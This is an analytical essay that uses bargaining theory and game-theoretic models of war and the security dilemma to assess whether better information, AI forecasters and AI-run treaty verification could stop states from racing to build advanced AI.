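# Skeptical arguments that better information and verification will not end AI races

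## What information is supposed to fix, and the argument that it cannot

An AI race is a competition in which states or companies develop advanced AI faster, or with less caution, than they would if their rivals held back. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of intellectual work, or the superintelligence that might follow it. People who favour racing expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace this view through American policy in *Against racing to AGI*. In 2024 a commission on relations with China advised Congress to set up an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called winning the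 race imperative.

Developing AI faster makes it less safe. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy allowing the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. A state that fears losing the race has the same reason to take fewer precautions.

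### The hope

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes several AI tools that might help rivals slow down. An AI forecaster with a strong record, trusted by both sides, could align their expectations about where the technology is going. Automated negotiators could search for deals that human diplomats don't have time to find, and could use each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. AI systems could also verify treaties, serving as arms inspectors with full access who leak no secrets. Verification could help in some cases, where every decision-maker would accept an agreement if each could trust the others to keep it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that sufficiently robust systems might enforce some treaty provisions, but warn that tools for making binding commitments could also be used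 for extortion.

Forethought's later piece *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a procedure for the inspector. Two parties jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through all of one party's data, asks for whatever seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both parties, along with a judgement of how good its access was. It then deletes the data. The most useful versions would need a level of reliability that Forethought considers technically difficult to achieve.

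In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) also argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. Sarah Kreps, in the 2025 collection, argues that uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation. She suggests that a fast race everyone can observe might be safer than a slow one they can't observe clearly.

All of these proposals assume that missing information is a major reason rivals do not restrain themselves. Whether that is true depends on why rivals fail to reach agreements, and the standard work on that question is about war.

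### Why rivals miss bargains that would spare them both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Both would therefore do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce, and Fearon tries to explain why they do not.

His example is a dispute over $100. Either side can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These peaceful deals exist because fighting is costly. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B fractions c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> of the stakes, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The result assumes that the states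 do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over.

Fearon gives three reasons rational states might fail to reach a settlement within this range. The first is private information, meaning facts about a state's strength, resolve or aims that it knows and its rival does not. If both sides in the $100 dispute feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can give both that much. They could correct this by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to lie. A state that looks stronger or more stubborn gets a better deal, so its rival discounts whatever it says. Fearon proves for a simple bargaining model that announcements that carry no penalty for lying leave the risk of war unchanged. Telling the truth can also give away a military advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief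 of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not have shown the Russians why they were wrong without revealing how it planned to win.

The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can hold it to its word. Fearon's main case is a shift in power, which an invented example can illustrate. Two fully informed states, A and B, dispute $100 a year. Both value next year's dollar at 90 cents today, so the whole stream is worth $1,000. War costs each side $100, and B's chance of winning the stream is 50 percent this year but 20 percent from next year on. Fighting now is therefore worth $400 to B. If B waits, A can offer at most the full $100 this year, and from next year A will offer only $10 a year, enough to match B's weakened war option. That package is worth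 $190 to B today, so B fights. Both states know that a permanent even split would give each of them $500, but A cannot commit to honouring it once A is stronger.

Fearon finds the remaining possibility, indivisible stakes, the least convincing because states can usually pay each other off, link one issue to another, or take turns.

Better information bears directly on the first of these obstacles. An inspector trusted by both sides could certify Japan's strength more credibly than Japan could by announcing it, and if the inspector kept the war plan secret, Japan would no longer be penalized for honesty. That is the best theoretical case for the Forethought proposal. Forethought concedes, however, that parties will sometimes gain by misrepresenting their position even to a neutral mediator. An auditor can count chips and read training logs, but there may be no record of how much a government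 would risk to stay ahead. Better negotiation tools might also find side payments that soften an indivisible issue, but knowledge alone does nothing about the power shift.

Fearon's argument is about war, and applying it to AI races requires care. War destroys value for both sides, so on Fearon's account no rational state prefers it to every possible settlement. But a race also produces technology that the racers want, so a state may prefer racing to mutual restraint.

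### Three games

Simple two-player games distinguish the possibilities. In each table below, a state and its rival choose whether to hold back or race. Each entry gives both sides' rankings of the result, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the state's first. The rankings for the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma follow Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985).

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

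| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

When both sides like mutual restraint best, each races only because it fears the other will. Perfect knowledge of the rival's payoffs helps a great deal, since it shows that the rival has nothing to gain from exploiting restraint. It does not remove all mistrust, because a state may still doubt that the rival trusts it in return, and how much mistrust it takes to make a state race depends on the payoffs. Fearon thinks two states could settle such a game simply by talking. If the game is repeated, each round of observed restraint builds a reputation for reliability.

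In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now the better choice for each side whatever the rival does, although both end up worse off than under mutual restraint. In a single round, perfect knowledge of the rival's payoffs only confirms that it will race. Repetition can make restraint the better choice, provided that each side can see what the other did and respond in kind. Suppose both hold back until one cheats, after which the other races for good. If the ranks are treated as amounts, restraint yields 3 a round, while cheating yields 4 once and 2 a round from then on. Restraint is then the better choice as long as a state values each round at least 50 percent as much as the one before it. Slower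 detection makes restraint harder to sustain. If the rival needs two rounds to catch the cheating instead of one, the required figure rises to about 71 percent.

Oye argues that the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation only if the players expect to keep meeting and no round changes the game itself. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who do not meet these conditions. Each prefers peace to an open gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and a dead man cannot retaliate. That threat therefore cannot restrain them, however long the future. AI rivals would be in the same position if one could gain a decisive advantage over the other.

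Deadlock differs from both games in that at least one side prefers an open race to mutual restraint. Here both do.

| Deadlock | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Knowing the rival's payoffs reveals that the two states have no shared interest in a pause. Observing its actions over many rounds does not help, because the threat to race in response does not deter a state that wants to race. Oye advises analysts who see conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why cooperation failed. In line with Fearon's reasoning about side payments, both states might still prefer a pause to a race if the pause came with concessions on other issues. But a state that expects a decisive advantage would want a very large concession and a reason to believe it would last.

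Researchers disagree about which game describes an AI race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that each ends up sabotaging the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states that race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, and concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead call the contest a trust dilemma, which is roughly a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, but lower the value of racing together to account for the danger of catastrophe and the value of racing alone to account for doubts about a decisive advantage. Racing is then no longer the better response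 to every choice the rival could make.

These disagreements matter because the payoffs depend partly on beliefs about AI, which evidence can change. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that if states believe losing control over superintelligence would be harmful enough, pausing is each state's best choice, even against a rival that races. Oye gives a precedent from Cold War nuclear arms talks, in which American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Any skeptical argument has to address the possibility that learning about the technology will change which game states are playing, even though learning a rival's payoffs cannot.

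### The skeptical argument

The case against the hope runs through six premises.

1. Rivals want incompatible things, or they fear each other's future power. Deadlock is an instance of the former and Fearon's power shift of the latter.
2. Facts about the present do not settle future intentions. An inspector may establish what a data centre trained last month. No inspection shows what its government will want in five years, perhaps under leaders who do not yet hold office.
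3. Monitoring good enough to reassure costs security. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled that checking one means intruding on a state's military and economic secrets.
4. A detected violation may come too late to answer. The gunslinger learns of the breach when the bullet arrives.
5. Leaders weigh the same facts differently, or ignore them. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took a rival's firmness as evidence that their own side was less likely to win a war.
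6. Past gains in intelligence and inspection did not stop arms competition. The supposed Soviet missile lead of the late 1950s, the Open Skies plans for mutual overflight and the weapons inspections in Iraq are the usual exhibits.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If two states are in a stag hunt, and each would race only because it fears the other will, modest reassurance may be enough, and imperfect inspectors can supply it. The claims about security costs and late detection depend on technology, and a confidential auditor is an attempt to make the claim about security costs false. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects early investment in verification to lower those costs and so widen what is politically possible. The historical premise mainly supports the other premises rather than adding a separate reason, and a few cases of continued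 competition cannot show how much worse things would have gone with less information.

Skeptics also draw conclusions of different strength from these premises. The mildest, which hardly anyone denies, is that information alone is not enough to end a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour cooperation, distinguish verification, which lets a state see what its rival is doing, from enforcement, which changes how much a state gains by cheating, and they want both. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also list enforcement alongside verification.

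A stronger conclusion is that information is not the main constraint, so effort spent on better forecasts and inspectors would do more good elsewhere. This is true if the race is a deadlock and mostly false if it is a stag hunt. If it is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the answer depends on whether rivals lack the means to catch cheating or the will to punish it.

The boldest skeptical argument is that better information makes AI races worse. Roussel and colleagues describe one way this could happen. In their model, greater certainty that superintelligence is achievable encourages racing, because the leader grows confident and the laggard desperate. But if information can make a laggard desperate, it strongly influences what states do, so a skeptic who calls it both dangerous and irrelevant has to explain why it moves them toward racing so much more readily than toward restraint.

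## The security dilemma and the limits of knowing a rival's intentions

Two states can arm against each other even though neither wants anything the other has. Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Herz argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each fears that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Because nobody can feel entirely secure, the accumulation continues. Herz had the atomic standoff of 1950 in mind but considered the pattern as old as human society.

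Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety reduce the safety of others. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so other states with coasts or colonies had reason to worry whatever Britain intended. A government that builds the most capable AI it can, purely so that nobody can use such a system against it, gives its rivals the same reason to worry.

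### What makes the dilemma severe

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether offensive arms look different from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. Even peaceful states then have reason to strike first and to react to every hint of a buildup. When defence has the advantage, each side can protect itself with forces that barely threaten the other. If the two kinds of arms look different, a state that buys only fortifications shows that it is not planning an invasion, and its neighbours get some warning if it starts buying the means to break through their fortifications.

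| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The dilemma is at its worst. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists, but both sides may be able to feel safe. Most of history fits here. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Peaceful states can identify each other and get warning, but aggression can still pay. | Peaceful states have little to fear. |

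People who expect AI to give its owner a decisive advantage are in effect predicting that it will favour attack. According to Katzke and Futerman, this would require military capability to leap ahead too quickly for rivals to match, and the system would have to defeat their nuclear deterrent. If progress is gradual, or if a lagging state can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, that state remains very dangerous to attack. Jervis treats secure nuclear retaliation as equivalent to a defensive advantage for this reason. But the nuclear comparison may be too comforting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes Hunter Ash's objection that a state can build a warhead and leave it unused. For people who fear superintelligence, building one and using it are the same act, and a rival that has held back cannot respond by starting its own project afterwards.

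Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon is a fort, which keeps invaders out but cannot cross a border. General-purpose AI has no such built-in limit. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's network, and a rival cannot infer the owner's intended use from the size of a training run. (Whether inspectors can tell military from civilian AI is a separate problem, which affects how intrusive they must be.) AI would therefore belong in the top left of Jervis's table if it gave a decisive advantage, and probably in the top right if it did not.

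Leaders can also misjudge whether a technology favors attack or defense. Before 1914 most European governments thought attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns favored defenders. Jervis thinks that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. A trusted forecast of what advanced AI can and cannot do might calm rivals in the same way, but it could also frighten them. Jervis adds that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if American and Soviet leaders had understood how much the vulnerability of their bombers and missiles favored striking first.

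### How much mistrust it takes to start a race

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a version of the security dilemma simple enough to calculate with. Applied to an AI race, one state's payoffs look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 1 | −l |
| **State races** | g | 0 |

Suppose each state gets a payoff of 0 if both race and 1 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets g and the state left behind gets −l. The game is a stag hunt when g is below 1 and l is above 0.

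The new element is doubt about the rival. An ordinary rival has the payoffs in the table. A determined racer will race whatever anyone else does. Call the probability that the rival is a determined racer μ, and suppose that an ordinary rival would hold back. The state can then expect:

- from holding back: (1 − μ) × 1 − μ × l
- from racing: (1 − μ) × g

Holding back is at least as good as racing when (1 − μ)(1 − g) ≥ μl, which rearranges to

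**μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)**

If g is 0.5 and l is 1, a state can rationally hold back as long as it thinks the chance of facing a determined racer is at most 33 percent. If l rises to 9, the limit drops to about 5 percent. If g is greater than 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and holding back in a single play is not rational however much the state trusts its rival.

The two sides of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb disagreed about the size of l. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". They could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about whether to build the bomb. Similarly, someone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage will assign a large l and demand near-certainty about China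 before supporting a pause.

Restraint is possible only if doubt about each state's intentions stays within a certain limit. If everyone knows that the United States is an ordinary state but China's record leaves too much doubt, the United States races out of fear. China expects this and races too, even if it is also an ordinary state. Even when doubt about both states is within the limit, each will still race if it expects the other to.

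This model is a problem for skeptics because the fear that they say makes information useless comes partly from a lack of information. In the model, two ordinary states race because neither can rule out that the other is determined to race. If both could prove that they were not, they would have no reason to continue.

In a hypothetical case, each state initially sees a 20 percent chance that the other is a determined racer. With g at 0.5 and l at 9, mutual restraint is possible only if that chance is below about 5.3 percent, so both race. They then admit an inspector who would expose a determined racer 80 percent of the time and never accuses an honest state. A clean report lowers the chance to about 4.8 percent, which makes mutual restraint possible even though the inspector would miss one determined racer in five.

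Watching what a rival does can help as well. In another version of the game, one state moves first and the other responds to what it sees. The first state now knows that racing will bring racing in return, so it can no longer expect to collect g. With perfectly accurate observation, its limit becomes 1/(1 + l), which is 50 percent when l is 1 and 10 percent when l is 9. But accuracy matters a lot when the stakes are high. If the second state mistakes restraint for racing just 5 percent of the time, and races whenever it thinks it sees racing, the 10 percent limit falls back to about 5 percent.

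### Intentions that do not exist yet

Skeptics reply that no inspection can reveal a rival's intentions. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) and a later book, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that a government's present intentions are ideas in the heads of a few decision-makers, and foreigners have almost no direct access to them. Foreigners can study what the government says, what its interests are and what it builds, but all of this is usually consistent with both peaceful and aggressive aims. Future intentions are even harder to know because the government has not formed them yet. The Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* applies this reasoning to those two countries. Because great powers cannot be confident that their peers are peaceful, they strengthen their forces and alliances, which can set off arms races and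 possibly wars.

Rosato's evidence comes from historical relationships that other scholars regard as trusting, including Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. In each, Rosato finds that the two sides still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage. This is good evidence that certainty is unavailable, but cooperation in the mistrust game requires only that suspicion stay below some limit, and Britain and the United States stayed at peace despite their remaining suspicion. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, also disagreed with Rosato about whether great powers can discern each other's intentions.

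Rosato's argument is strongest when the limit is low. The 20 percent suspicion in the inspection example could consist of a 10 percent chance that the rival is already racing in secret and a 10 percent chance that it is complying now but will race later, perhaps under a new leader. A flawless inspector can rule out only the secret programme. After a clean report, the remaining suspicion is about 11 percent, twice what a state can tolerate when l is 9. Better inspection can't reduce it further, because the rival has not yet decided whether to race later.

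A state may learn more from its rival's behaviour. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a model by Andrew Kydd in which the states play twice. Holding back in the first round is risky, but it lets a state find out whether the rival reciprocates. If the rival does, both can hold back in the second. If determined racers always race and both rounds carry equal stakes, the limit for taking that first risk rises from about 5 percent to 14 percent when g is 0.5 and l is 9. Jervis similarly recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other defects. These methods work well against a rival that cannot help revealing its intentions, but a patient rival can cooperate in the early rounds and race when the stakes are higher.

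Jervis has a better answer to the problem of future intentions, which is that inspection can still relieve immediate worries and warn of coming dangers. A state does not have to predict a rival's change of course if it will learn of the change in time to respond. In the game, warning reduces l, the loss from a later betrayal. If l fell from 9 to 1, the limit would return to 33 percent and an 11 percent suspicion would be tolerable. Uncertainty about the future therefore defeats restraint only if the warning comes too late to use. For AI, that depends on how quickly a state could go from compliance to a decisive lead, which no theory of intentions can settle.

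### Does better information make tragic races rarer?

A race is tragic when both states would have preferred to stop. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, shows that such a race can start without psychological bias, because a military buildup can give rational observers good reason to become more afraid of the state behind it. But Kydd's later work, quoted by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, concludes that tragic spirals are probably "a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves". States that want only security gradually recognise each other, so most of the remaining conflicts involve a state with aggressive aims.

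That is encouraging for anyone building better monitoring, but it also gives skeptics an argument. If information prevents the races caused by misunderstanding, the races that still occur will mostly be ones that information cannot stop.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that Kydd's optimism does not always carry over to long relationships. In their repeated game, the two states take turns moving first, and each time there is a small chance that the other side will mistake restraint for racing. The outcome then depends on who knows about the mistake.

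Suppose a state receives a false signal that its rival is racing, and the rival doesn't know about the signal. The state concludes that its rival is probably a determined racer and starts racing. The rival knows that it held back, so it sees this as unprovoked and becomes suspicious in turn. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race from then on and neither risks stopping. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see something similar in the tension over Taiwan, where Washington and Beijing each say that their own policy has not changed and that the other side is upsetting the status quo.

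Making such mistakes rarer does not necessarily help. In another version of the model, each generation of leaders remembers only the rival's last move. Conflict then comes and goes in cycles, and the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero even as the chance of a mistake approaches zero. Conflicts last longer when mistakes are very rare, because an apparent breach then looks like proof of bad intent instead of a mistake that can be excused. Conflict does disappear if the states' initial mistrust shrinks to zero along with the chance of a mistake.

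This result supports the skeptic less than it appears to, because it depends on leaders who care only about the present and remember very little. More importantly, two ordinary rivals eventually settle into permanent restraint if both can see the false signal. The state that held back understands why its rival is racing and keeps holding back until the rival receives an accurate signal. An auditor who reports the same findings to both governments, as Forethought proposes, would create this kind of shared knowledge. Satellites and spies usually don't, since each side keeps its conclusions to itself. In an AI race, though, states that need several rounds to correct a mistake may not get them if one could win a decisive advantage in the meantime.

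### Testing the Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman think AI rivals can escape the security dilemma. They start from two premises that advocates of racing already accept, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. An American project would therefore threaten China's survival, and China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If the project survived, its builders could lose control of a system stronger than any army. If they kept control, a handful of people would have enough power to overturn American democracy. They conclude that winning alone is much worse than mutual restraint, so a state would race only if it expected its rival to race.

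On this reading, even quite poor verification can work. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state never needs to be certain that its rival will hold back, and that it needs less trust as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. In their example, a state gets 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for being left behind. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is about an 89 percent chance that its rival is determined to race.

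That high tolerance comes from the assumption that being left behind is barely worse than racing together, 0 against 1. Another example in the same paper gives a very different impression. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build the system instead, which it regards as equally disastrous. A government concerned only with survival would build. Verification could reverse that decision by bringing the 20 percent below 10. A clean report from the imperfect inspector described earlier would lower it to about 5 percent. But if half the suspicion concerned what China might decide later, even a clean report from a flawless inspector would leave 11 percent, and the United States would still build. Katzke and Futerman would add the dangers of war and domestic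 tyranny to the 10 percent, and their conclusion depends on the size of those dangers, which could easily be large enough to make holding back the better choice.

Whether restraint makes sense also depends on what governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek survival rather than dominance, yet they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how likely catastrophe must be before restraint makes sense for a state that values winning for its own sake. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent and a stag hunt when it is above. If the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing, a low enough chance of catastrophe produces deadlock.

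Crossing the 10 percent line brings little safety at first. Under the same payoffs, where losing is as bad as winning is good and a mutual race has even odds, a state that sees an 11 percent chance of catastrophe can tolerate only about a 10 percent chance that its rival is determined to race. At a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, it can tolerate 37 percent. A modest change in states' beliefs about the danger of AI therefore does more for restraint than knowing considerably more about each other.

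Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about the technical side of verification because a superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They note, however, that smaller or more dispersed training runs would make verification harder. They see political will as the bigger obstacle. Skeptics can agree, but political will depends partly on how dangerous governments believe racing to be. If governments thought racing would probably destroy them, even mediocre inspections might be enough.

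## Why states may race when nothing is hidden

In the mistrust game, two ordinary states race because neither knows what kind of rival it faces. In several other models of conflict, each state knows how strong its rival is, what the rival wants and what each side would lose by fighting, yet the two still fight or arm at great expense. If AI rivals are in this position, even a perfect inspector could tell them nothing useful.

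### Advantages that compound

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, accept that rivals do better in the short run by settling. But if doing better than a rival now makes a state stronger later, the rewards of victory compound, and a state that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

Suppose two equal states dispute an income of 100 a year. If they settle, each gets 50 a year but spends 20 on arms to deter the other, leaving 30. If they fight, they destroy half of this year's 100. The winner takes the remaining 50, then collects the full 100 every later year with no rival to arm against. This year, fighting is worth 5 to each state (an even chance of 50, less 20 for arms), which is 25 less than settling. In every later year, fighting is worth 50 (an even chance of 100), which is 20 more than settling. Fighting is therefore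 better for a state that values each year at more than about 56 percent of the one before.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience helped sustain cooperation, because a state that cared about the future had more to lose from a breakdown. Here patience leads to war, because a single fight can settle the contest for good. Garfinkel and Skaperdas likewise conclude that war becomes more likely as the future matters more. People who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage expect this kind of contest, with a very large prize.

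### Arming that makes peace worth less

States that never fight can still spend heavily on arms. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack, can be used to seize territory, and give a state more say in other disputes. Both states would gain by agreeing to buy fewer, but they can only cut until one of them would find it worthwhile to attack. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

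When a state spends more on arms to deter an attack, it also becomes harder to deter, because the spending makes peace worth less to it. Suppose a state has an income of 100 a year, conquering its neighbour would raise that to 160, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. If it spends 10 on arms, peace is worth 90, and attacking is better than peace only if its chance of winning is above 56 percent. If it spends 30, peace is worth 70 and that threshold drops to 44 percent. The neighbour then has to arm more heavily to keep the chance of a successful attack below 44 percent, which makes peace worth less to the neighbour too.

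Unlike the usual security dilemma, this reason to race does not depend on doubt about a rival's aims. It also complicates Jervis's view that an advantage for attackers makes things worse. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) extends Fearon's model and argues that a greater advantage for attackers can improve outcomes under some conditions.

Fearon's feedback loop probably applies less to AI than to tanks. Money spent on tanks is lost to the civilian economy, but a data centre that trains military models can also be used to design drugs, so building it may make peace more valuable to its owner. The loop would still apply to purely military spending, such as hardening data centres against attack.

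### A promise the leader will not keep

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power like those in Fearon's account of commitment problems. The rising state has to promise its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting now, and it has to deliver much of that after the shift.

Imagine a leader and a laggard in AI. Today's stake is worth 100 to whoever gets it, and the future is worth 900. If the laggard sprints now, it has an even chance of winning everything at a cost of 100, so sprinting is worth 400. If it waits, its bargaining power falls to 20 percent. The leader can offer it all of today's 100, but after that the laggard will get only a fifth of the 900, or 180. Waiting is therefore worth at most 280, and the laggard sprints. (The earlier example of a power shift was harsher, because the stronger state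 there conceded only what its rival could have won by fighting.)

If the leader also loses 100 in the contest, each side can expect 400 from it. A 500/500 split would be better for both. The laggard would even accept 100 today and a little over 300 later, since that is slightly more than 400 in total. But once the laggard is weak, the leader can give it 180 instead of 300 and keep the extra 120. Both sides know this in advance, so the deal would fail even if an auditor certified every number in the example.

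The problem gets worse as the future becomes more valuable. The laggard would wait if the future were worth 500 or less, but if it were worth 9,000, the leader would gain 2,550 by breaking its promise. Forecasts of enormous economic growth from AI therefore make the promise harder to believe.

Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in surprise attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and in disputes over things that confer power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. An AI treaty could easily become a dispute of the last kind, because a state that gives up chips or accepts a freeze while it is behind will have less leverage at the next negotiation.

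Powell also argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. Two states that cannot divide a prize would both rather draw lots for it than fight at the same odds, but nothing would make the loser accept the result. A decisive lead in AI may be a prize like this.

Powell's historical evidence comes from wars that are hard to blame on missing information. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was uncertain about his aims and became readier to fight as it grew surer of them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him". In the standard bargaining model, Britain would have satisfied Hitler if it had known what he wanted. A fully informed state in that model always prefers appeasing a dissatisfied rival to fighting, however large the concession, because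 it keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war. Powell accepts that uncertainty was profound for most of the 1930s but thinks Britain and Germany would have fought without it. Civil wars offer similar evidence. Fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

These cases show that conflict can occur even when states have good information, but not that AI rivals face a large enough shift in power to cause it. In the example, the laggard sprints because it still has an even chance of winning. If that chance were 38 percent or less, waiting would be at least as good. The argument therefore applies best to a state that is close behind and expects to fall much further back. A state already far behind might consider sabotage or a military strike instead.

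### How deadlock differs

Both states in the example would accept an enforceable 500/500 split, since each expects only 400 from the contest. This distinguishes the laggard from a state in deadlock, though it may look like one because it prefers racing to the restraint it can actually get.

If racing also gives each state new technology worth 300, which neither would get under restraint, each expects 700 from racing. No division of 1,000 can give both that much, so there is no deal for a guarantor to guarantee. This is called deadlock, and in this example it arises whenever the technology a state gains by racing is worth more than the race costs it.

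A commitment problem and a deadlock can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in both a well-informed government turns down a treaty. But solving a commitment problem requires some way to hold the future winner to its word, while in a deadlock the states would first have to find racing less attractive or restraint more attractive.

### Slower shifts and repeated bargaining

Repeated dealings might hold a leader to its promise, as they sustained restraint in the prisoner's dilemma. For this to work, the injured party must have enough information to notice a breach and must be able to punish it. This fails in the 100/900 example because the laggard loses most of its power to punish in a single step.

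If power shifts more slowly, the same deal can work. Suppose the stake is 100 every year, and each state values next year's stake at 90 percent of this year's, so the future is again worth 900. The laggard's power still falls from 50 percent to 20 percent, but over three years. Each row below uses that year's values.

| Year | Laggard's power | Value of sprinting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
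| 1 | 50% | 400 | 406 |
| 2 | 44% | 340 | 343 |
| 3 | 37% | 270 | 280 |
| 4 onward | 20% | 100 | 200 |

In the first year, the leader offers the laggard the full 100. The laggard knows that the leader must offer it at least 340 in the second year to stop it from sprinting then. That 340 is worth 306 today, so waiting is worth 406. The laggard doesn't need to trust the leader's character, because its own ability to sprint next year protects it. The leader gives up almost the whole stake during the first three years, but it is still better off than it would be in a contest.

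The argument therefore depends on how quickly power shifts. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that explanations like Powell's rely on large, rapid economic shifts in power, which they say are exceedingly rare. Advocates of racing could reply that superintelligence would be the exception. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because each advance in AI may bring only a modest advantage over the one before. Decisive power might require being fifteen such advances ahead, and rivals could prevent that by copying or stealing the leader's models or by sabotaging its data centres.

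Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue plausibly that theft and sabotage might keep the laggard strong enough to enforce a bargain. But sabotage can also start the conflict that the bargain was meant to avoid. They recognise the danger of escalation and leave open whether states should rely on such threats. They also acknowledge that self-improving AI could produce a sudden lead, although they think it would also make losing control more likely.

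### Sharing the gains

A leader could make defeat less frightening by promising its rival a share of the benefits of advanced AI. But such a promise depends on enforcement, and in the 100/900 example the laggard cannot believe it. Sharing works better if the loser receives the benefits whether or not the winner remains generous, because that changes the payoffs of the contest.

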